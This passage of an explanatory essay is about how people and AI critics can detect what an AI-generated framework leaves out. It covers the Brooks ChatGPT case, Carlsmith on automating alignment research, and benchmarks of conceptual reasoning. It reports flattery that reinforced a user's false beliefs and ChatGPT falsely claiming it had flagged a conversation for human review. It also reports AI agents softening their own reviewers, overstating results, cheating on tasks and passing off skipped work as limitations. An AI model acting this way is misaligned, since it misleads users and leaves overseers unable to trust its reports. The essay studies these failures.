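Unlike Nguyen's typical reader, Brooks never stopped looking for errors. His questions were sensible, but he put them to ChatGPT, the system that had produced the theory. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, beginning on the first night, when it replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". A week later he asked whether it was stuck in some role-playing loop, and it assured him that the work was real.

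Brooks also asked other people. Several old friends were enthusiastic. His brother told him to snap out of it, and ChatGPT responded with a long message arguing that Brooks wasn't having delusions of grandeur. Milton reports that Brooks also described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that he would be a genius almost without precedent if the theory were viable. The reply did not address the harder question of whether it was viable.

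On 24 May, after a second round of messages to experts went unanswered, Brooks tried Gemini again. He realised his earlier prompts had been leading, so he presented the theory as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that he had made such a discovery at close to zero. Brooks spent the next half hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, and ChatGPT eventually said that the discoveries were false.

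The Times attributes Gemini's verdict to the fact that it received the whole story at once, whereas ChatGPT had built it up over many messages. The reporters also gave excerpts from the original conversation to Claude Opus 4 and another version of Gemini, and both continued it much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that a conversation's history can matter more than which company's model continues it. The neutral wording may also have helped, since Gemini had praised the theory about a week earlier in response to a leading question from Brooks.

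### What the transcript showed Adler

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied all of Brooks's conversations. According to Milton, he applied OpenAI's own safety tools to one conversation of more than 200 messages. They classified 86% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Nolan (2025) quotes Adler's view that OpenAI could detect this behaviour but had not connected the signal to the rest of its safety system.

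ChatGPT also nearly persuaded Adler of a false claim about itself. After Brooks discovered the truth, it repeatedly told him that it had flagged their conversation for review by people at OpenAI. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT couldn't do this, but the claims were so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Adler's expertise didn't stop the claim from seeming plausible, but it gave him a reason to doubt it, and he knew where to check.

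Brooks had no history of mental illness, and it would be unfair to explain the case by some defect in him. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his own therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025 and now works for an organisation that supports people with similar experiences.

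Nolan reports that researchers had found at least 17 cases of people falling into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. We can't tell from press reports how common such cases are, because reporters don't cover people who ask a chatbot about pi and come to no harm. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the system responds to people in distress. Brooks's experience is better evidence of how a false framework can survive repeated questioning than of how current systems usually behave.

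### Advice for people who think they have made a breakthrough

Guidance from 2025 for people who believe they have made a scientific breakthrough with an AI's help is close to what Brooks worked out for himself. It advises them to take the idea to a leading model with which they haven't discussed it, and to decide in advance how they will treat the answer. If the idea survives, it recommends stating a specific hypothesis, recording what it predicts, and running an experiment that would reveal the error if the hypothesis were false.

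Some readers objected that good scientists don't always begin with a testable hypothesis. Charles Darwin, for instance, explained many existing observations. Others thought it better to engage with a model's criticisms than to commit to accepting its verdict. The guidance's author largely agreed about how science works, but worried that people who had been misled would assume that any exception applied to them. These people had usually already received plenty of feedback on details, but no judgement of whether the whole project made sense.

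One reader's experience suggests the worry was justified. The reader recognised their own project in the description and felt crushed, but then half-convinced themselves that the warning didn't apply because the AI had only helped organise their reasoning, and carried on. The reader also saw a risk that such warnings would discourage people with sensible ideas. We don't know how often either happens.

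### Would readers notice a missing part?

The studies of research ideas, exam answers and learning don't show whether readers would notice if a framework left out the hard part, because none of them tested this directly. For expert readers, the study of research proposals by Si and colleagues probably comes closest. The first reviewers overlooked many weaknesses that they could have found before anyone ran an experiment. But these reviewers knew that their job was to judge the proposals, and someone who reads an AI's answer out of curiosity has less reason to look for faults.

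How readers respond to errors in a text is poor evidence of how they respond to omissions. A team including Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky asked people to think aloud while they used an AI application to answer factual questions. Inconsistencies in the explanations were among the features that affected whether people relied on the answers. A careful reader can find an inconsistency by comparing two sentences, but to find an omission, they have to think of something the text doesn't mention.

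Researchers could directly test whether leaving something out of an explanation harms readers' understanding without their noticing. They could write two equally long and clear explanations of how to measure the effect of a voluntary tutoring programme. One would mention that keener pupils may have signed up, and the other would use the same space to explain averages. Each group of readers would see one explanation, rate how well they understood the method, and then predict what would happen if the school sent everyone. If both groups felt equally sure but only the readers told about keener pupils predicted a smaller benefit, the omission would have harmed the other group's understanding without their noticing.

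The researchers should record what readers say unprompted before asking whether anything was missing, because the question would lead many readers to look for gaps when they otherwise wouldn't have. They would also need a comparison group that read the complete explanation. If 70% of those who read the incomplete explanation said that something important was missing, but 60% of those who read the complete one said the same, most of the complaints would reflect general suspicion rather than discovery of the gap.

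## Ways to find the missing part, and how far each can be trusted

Five checks are more useful than general suspicion for finding what a particular framework has left out. A reader can write down what an adequate answer must do before seeing the framework's answer, look for counterexamples, replace suggestive names with neutral symbols, try to derive something new from the framework, and ask somebody who hasn't seen the explanation to restate the problem.

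We can try all five on an invented example. Someone asks a language model what it means for a system to have a goal. The model replies that a system's goal is the state its behaviour makes more likely. By this definition, a thermostat's goal is a room at 20 degrees, and the goal of a cat stalking a mouse is a caught mouse. The model adds that we needn't settle whether either of them has a mind.

### Conditions written beforehand

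Suppose the person had first written down what any answer must get right:

- A falling rock has no goal.
- A bad chess player who usually loses is still trying to win.
- A runner who wears out her shoes isn't running in order to wear them out.

The definition fails all three conditions. Under it, a falling rock's goal is to be on the ground, because falling makes that more likely. The chess player's goal is to lose, because he makes his own defeat more likely, and the runner's goal includes ruining her shoes. The hard part is telling an aim from an effect or a failure, and the definition treats them all alike. We ask about a system's goal largely because the goal can differ from what the system brings about.

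Writing the conditions first matters because a reader who already likes the definition may decide that the rock does, in a sense, seek the ground. Aristotle held something similar, that heavy bodies move by nature towards the centre of the universe. The reader can still agree with him, but a written condition makes it obvious that this is a change of mind and needs an argument.

However, people can only write down the conditions they think of. Someone who listed a thermostat, a cat and a guided missile would have found that the definition was correct for all three.

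### Counterexamples and repairs

The wording of an answer can suggest further cases. A reader who sees "makes more likely" should ask "more likely than what?" Suppose the bad chess player wins 10 of every 100 games and loses the other 90. The table compares his results with three things that might have happened instead.

| What would have happened otherwise | Chance of a win, otherwise and with him playing | Chance of a loss, otherwise and with him playing | His goal, by the definition |
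| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody plays | 0%, 10% | 0%, 90% | Both winning and losing |
| An average player takes his seat | 50%, 10% | 50%, 90% | Losing |
| Someone moves his pieces at random | 1%, 10% | 99%, 90% | Winning |

If the comparison is random behaviour, winning is the chess player's goal again, but the rock still has a goal under the definition, because a rock that moved in random directions would be less likely to reach the ground. The definition may also fail to count curing patients as the goal of a doctor who bleeds them because he thinks bleeding cures fever, since he may do more harm than someone who picks treatments at random.

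The defender could now add exceptions for rocks and mistaken doctors. The models in the Counterexample Game made repairs of this kind, and their definitions grew longer without becoming more accurate. Asking what the counterexamples have in common is more useful, because a counterexample can refute a claim without revealing which assumption was wrong, as Bohm's theory did. The rock and the doctor reveal the same omission, since in both cases the definition infers an aim from a result.

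### Neutral symbols

McDermott's remedy for impressive names in computer programs also works on definitions. If we replace "goal" with K, a system's K is the state its behaviour makes more likely. The rock's K is being on the ground and the chess player's K is losing. Neither statement sounds wrong any more, because K is only a name for a likely effect. The definition doesn't imply that a system tries to reach its K, can fail to reach it, or would take another route if the usual one were blocked. Readers who assumed these things got them from the word "goal".

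We can go further and write the definition as an inequality. If S is the state and B is the system's behaviour, S is the system's K when

P(S | B) > P(S | ?).

The question mark stands for the missing comparison, so a reader who tries to write the formula will find the problem in the chess table without having to think of chess.

Replacing terms with neutral symbols helps show what a definition contains, but not whether it contains enough for a given purpose. An engineer who wants to predict where loose rocks will end up may need only K. Renaming also doesn't help much when the difficulty is already inside one of the symbols, as in the off-switch game.

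### Deriving something new

Someone who understands what a goal is can usually predict things that weren't in the explanation. For example, they can predict that a hungry cat will probably try an open window if the door between it and its food is closed. In 1890 the psychologist William James contrasted iron filings, which stay pressed against a card that separates them from a magnet, with Romeo, who soon finds a way round a wall that separates him from Juliet.

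We can't derive any of this from the constructed definition. The cat's behaviour has made eating more likely so far, but the cat could still keep pushing at the closed door until it starves.

To improve on this, we might say that a system has a goal if, when circumstances change, it changes its behaviour in ways that still bring the state about. We can then predict that the cat will try the window and that a rock on a table won't go round the edge to reach the floor. This definition excludes the rock without a special exception, but it doesn't yet account for the doctor, whose changes of treatment may all be useless.

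A new result is good evidence for a framework only when it bears on what made the question difficult, because a framework can produce many results without addressing that difficulty. Researchers derived a great deal from correlation, but they couldn't use those results to predict what would happen if somebody moved a barometer's needle. Some good frameworks make no predictions that an experiment could test. Carnap's separation of two meanings of "confirms", for example, was valuable because it exposed a bad argument.

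### A reader who hasn't seen the answer

The last check is to give a colleague the question without the model's answer and ask her what makes it hard. She might write that everything a system does has many effects, and that she can't see how to tell which one was its goal, especially if it never achieves that goal. The person who asked can then look for this difficulty in the model's answer and find that it is missing. The colleague hasn't read the thermostat and cat examples, which could have made the question seem clear and led her to stop looking.

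She may still overlook the hard part herself. She may also describe a confusion that a good answer should clear up, like the child who wanted to subtract infinity from both sides.

### Einstein's definition of simultaneity

The constructed definition was easy to fault. Knowing what to do is harder when a good framework fails the same checks, as Albert Einstein's definition of simultaneity could have.

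In "On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies" (1905), Einstein asked what it means to say that two events happen at the same time. He saw little difficulty when they happen in the same place, as when a train arrives beside a watch whose hand is pointing to seven. For events far apart he gave a procedure. Send light from a clock at A to a mirror beside a clock at B, and let it return. Einstein stipulated that the light takes as long to go as to come back. If it leaves A at time t₁ and returns at t₃, it reached B at

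t₂ = (t₁ + t₃) / 2.

The clocks agree if the one at B showed t₂ when the light arrived. Two distant events are simultaneous if clocks that agree in this way show the same time for both. If a laser pulse leaves the Earth at noon and returns from a mirror on the Moon 2.6 seconds later, it hit the mirror 1.3 seconds after noon.

Einstein combined this definition with the principle that the same laws of physics, including the same speed of light, hold for everyone in steady motion. Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a fast train. For the passengers, the light has equally far to go in each direction, so it reaches both ends at once. For people beside the track, the back of the train moves towards the light while the front moves away from it. If they measure the train's speed as 0.6 of the speed of light, and each half of the train as the distance light covers in one second, the light takes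 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625 seconds to reach the back and 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 seconds to reach the front. The two arrivals are simultaneous for the passengers but not for the people beside the track, and both groups are right.

Einstein therefore discarded part of the old question, the assumption that two distant events either happen together or don't, regardless of who observes them. In his theory, there is no answer until somebody specifies whose clocks to use. He gave his reasons openly, and his theory also explains why the old assumption had seemed safe, since observers barely disagree at everyday speeds and distances. If two events 100 kilometres apart along a track are simultaneous for passengers on a train moving at 30 metres per second, they are about 0.03 billionths of a second apart for people beside the track.

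The theory also led to new predictions. A clock moving at speed v should run slow by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, it should advance 8 seconds while the clocks it passes advance 10. Physicists at CERN tested this effect in the 1970s with muons, particles that last 2.2 microseconds on average when at rest. Muons circulating at nearly the speed of light lasted about 64 microseconds, as the theory predicts.

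Einstein's definition works very well for deriving new results. It also works if we replace the word "simultaneous" with K, because the procedure still specifies which clock readings to compare.

A careful physicist could have used any of the other three checks to reject Einstein's account of simultaneity. Before 1905, almost anyone listing adequacy conditions would have accepted that events simultaneous for one person are simultaneous for everyone. The flash on the train would then have looked like a counterexample. A colleague who restated the problem would probably have asked how to find out whether distant events *really* happen together, which is the part Einstein dropped.

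Failing one of these three checks is therefore a reason to ask for an argument, and Einstein had one. Someone defending the constructed definition of a goal could also drop the condition about the rock, but would need a better reason than that the definition requires it. New results that would settle the question can take a long time to arrive. Physicists first measured the slowing of moving clocks directly in the 1930s, long after people had to decide what to think of Einstein's theory.

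### Evaluating the answer and evaluating its source

All five checks evaluate an answer, but a reader can also evaluate the process that produced it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws this distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which discusses whether people can safely hand over to AI systems the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

One of Carlsmith's examples is a textbook on string theory. We could judge its accuracy by checking its contents or by finding out who wrote it and how, and people usually do both. When a human colleague submits research, we often have good evidence that she was trying to do it well and not merely to please us. Carlsmith notes that this kind of evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so we have to rely more on checking the output.

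This difference is especially important for omissions. If an honest colleague doesn't mention a gap in her framework, that is some evidence that she looked and found none. The lack of any mention is much weaker evidence when the framework comes from a model whose training rewarded complete-looking answers.

Researchers can evaluate an AI system itself by studying how it behaves on tasks they can check, then using the results to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. They can also examine what happens inside it. A system that deliberately misled its testers could distort both kinds of evidence, so Carlsmith considers it especially important to detect and prevent such deception. But most of his discussion of evaluation concerns systems that aren't trying to deceive their testers, because they can still flatter people or exploit flaws in the grading.

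### Why conceptual research is harder to evaluate

Carlsmith divides research by how people can judge it. In some fields, researchers can try to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In most of science, the questions are less clear-cut, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but scientists can use further experiments and mathematics to help answer them. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people rely mainly on thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right.

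Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating ordinary science but a weak one on conceptual questions, where disagreement is widespread and persistent. Experts even disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standards an AI system should meet. He doesn't dismiss human judgement on these questions, though. He sees some progress in philosophy and ethics, and he already found the best models of 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He also points out that conceptual work might be easier to automate in one respect, since nobody has to wait for an experiment.

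He proposes starting with research that people can evaluate by experiment. If AI systems could do this work as well as top human experts, they could run a huge number of studies on evaluation itself. Some would test ways of helping human judges, such as splitting a hard evaluation into smaller tasks or having AI systems debate each other. Others would examine how habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another, or what goes on inside a model. People could then use whatever worked to evaluate conceptual research.

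One objection is that experimental science also depends on conceptual thinking. Suppose two laboratories measure how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger. One consistently gets 1 millisecond and the other consistently gets 10. The first laboratory has measured how quickly the messenger leaves the gap between cells. It assumed, without saying so, that reabsorption removes the messenger, but most of it drifts away. The scientists could repeat both measurements for years without learning this, unless somebody asks whether the first one measures what it is supposed to. An AI system that does experiments but doesn't ask such questions could produce many misleading results about evaluation.

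Carlsmith's categories partly meet this objection, because they depend on how people can judge an idea, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Once somebody suggests that the messenger drifts away, scientists can test the suggestion. Physicists could also check relativity's predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, although he agrees that it was conceptual progress. But being able to test an idea doesn't tell us how often an AI researcher would fail to think of it.

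The proposal also depends on whether evaluation methods that work on checkable questions will work on questions that can't be checked. Carlsmith admits that the methods are harder to test in philosophy, where there are fewer agreed answers. He also leaves open how far they can go. His example is untrained online workers judging new research in string theory, who might not get much help from splitting the task into pieces and listening to AI debates. His case for starting with experiments is still reasonable, since the results could at least show which methods fail when the answers are known.

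### AI systems as critics

Readers short of time will probably ask another AI system to do the checking. In the Counterexample Game, Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether counterexamples were valid. To test its judgment, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 of the counterexamples without knowing which round each came from. On average, the five people accepted 32% of them, while Opus accepted 60%.

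The five people made 300 judgements in all. Opus's judgement differed in 108 cases, and in 96 of those it accepted a counterexample that the person had rejected. For example, one model's counterexample to a definition of a game was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game. Opus classified it as a game, appealing to developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage.

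The people didn't agree with one another especially well either. For instance, they split three to two over whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" is a counterexample to defining an accusation as saying that someone did something wrong. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, pairs of people scored between 0.10 and 0.38, while Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46 with individual people. Opus was therefore about as good as another person at telling better counterexamples from worse ones. But it was much more lenient, so Drucker and Mahowald treat its validity rates for the rest of their experiment as upper limits.

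A lenient judge of counterexamples can do damage by encouraging people to repair definitions that have nothing wrong with them. Greenblatt describes a different kind of leniency, in which AI reviewers overlook real faults. He found that a separate copy of a model gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work, provided he asked it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work he repeatedly encountered four problems:

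- When an AI system launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that produced softer reviews.
- Write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a system had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for exactly that kind of cheating.
- Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poorly correlated with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.
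- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody told them what kind to look for.

Greenblatt also noticed that models defended skipped work by calling it a documented limitation or future work, and that this often satisfied AI reviewers. A gap can therefore appear in a list of limitations without any sign that the missing part was essential. Like his other observations, these come from one user's experience, and he gives no rates.

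Both kinds of leniency could come from a tendency to accept whatever text the model is given, whether it is an objection or a flattering summary. This is a guess, but it suggests a way to use AI critics. A reader could first give a fresh copy of the model only the question and ask what makes the question hard, then show it the framework. The framework's wording would then be less likely to mislead the critic.

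Asking several copies of a model is less useful than it seems. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of missing an omission. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they all miss the same things, it is still 40%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that evidence from AI research agents can have this problem. The agents may share weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and their outputs may share assumptions and methods, so their uncertainties are correlated. A model from another company may help more, but only to the extent that its training leads it to miss different things.

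### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains the best available measurements of how well models judge conceptual arguments. The index combines three tests and is scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and the highest possible score is 100.

| Test | Weight | What a model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMCA | 60% | Rate arguments against a position as experts would |
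| ACCoRD | 20% | Give consistent probabilities and preferences |
| DTBench | 20% | Answer multiple-choice questions about decision theory |

LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. Experts rated each argument on criteria such as how central its target is to the text and how successfully it attacks that target, then gave an overall rating. They rated arguments because people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree on the answer to the original question.

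*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of LMCA and one of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes on it. The mistake concerns an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection, that the first premise already contains an "ought", sounds right but is mistaken. The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so somebody who thinks that nobody has any moral duties could accept it. Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better objection is that the *second* premise is the moral one, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes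 they ought to do. The experts rated that objection between 0.95 and 1.

ACCoRD tests whether a model contradicts itself. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to two claims both being true than to the first being true. The index uses 567 hand-checked constraints of this kind. Inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, but passing the test is only weak evidence that its reasoning is sound, because a model could apply the constructed definition of a goal to rocks, runners and chess players with perfect consistency.

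DTBench has 407 scored questions with correct answers. They are about choices in which an agent faces near copies of itself or someone who can predict its behaviour. Random guessing gets 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. Expert ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would get only about 85 on LMCA, and full marks on the rest of the index would bring the total to 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. New models will be added to the public leaderboard, so the highest score may soon be out of date.

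A high LMCA score mainly shows agreement with a small group of experts, because Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments. But she and the other raters agreed with one another more closely than models agreed with people. Style may be a bigger problem, because in the 2025 version, arguments written by models were disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspected that a model could score well by recognising these differences without judging the reasoning.

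The scoring method also does little to detect leniency. Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Suppose experts rate three objections 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a model rates them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, but if the cutoff for accepting an objection is 0.5, only one passes on the experts' ratings and all three pass on the model's. A model could therefore score well on LMCA and still be as lenient as Opus 4.5 was with counterexamples.

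### Noticing an objection that nobody has made

In LMCA, the model rates objections that somebody has already written, whereas the reader of a mistaken framework has to find the objection. A model might give a high rating to the complaint that the constructed definition can't distinguish aims from effects, yet not raise that complaint when asked to review the definition.

Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing whether models can produce objections. One model writes a new argument against a text, and another rates it using the experts' ratings of existing arguments. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add such a test to the index. The test would be closer to what readers need, but a model can write a good objection, such as that "state" is vague in the definition of a goal, and still miss the most important one.

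Researchers could test whether a model detects omissions much as they could test human readers, by giving it both complete explanations and ones with an essential part removed. But they would need explanations that weren't in the model's training data, or it could find the gap using a memorized copy of the original.

A reviewer's record of finding gaps elsewhere would matter most when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. A reader can check the objection that the definition of a goal ignores failure by thinking of the chess player, but a verdict that the definition is complete contains no particular claim to check, so the reader has to decide from that record how far to trust the reviewer.
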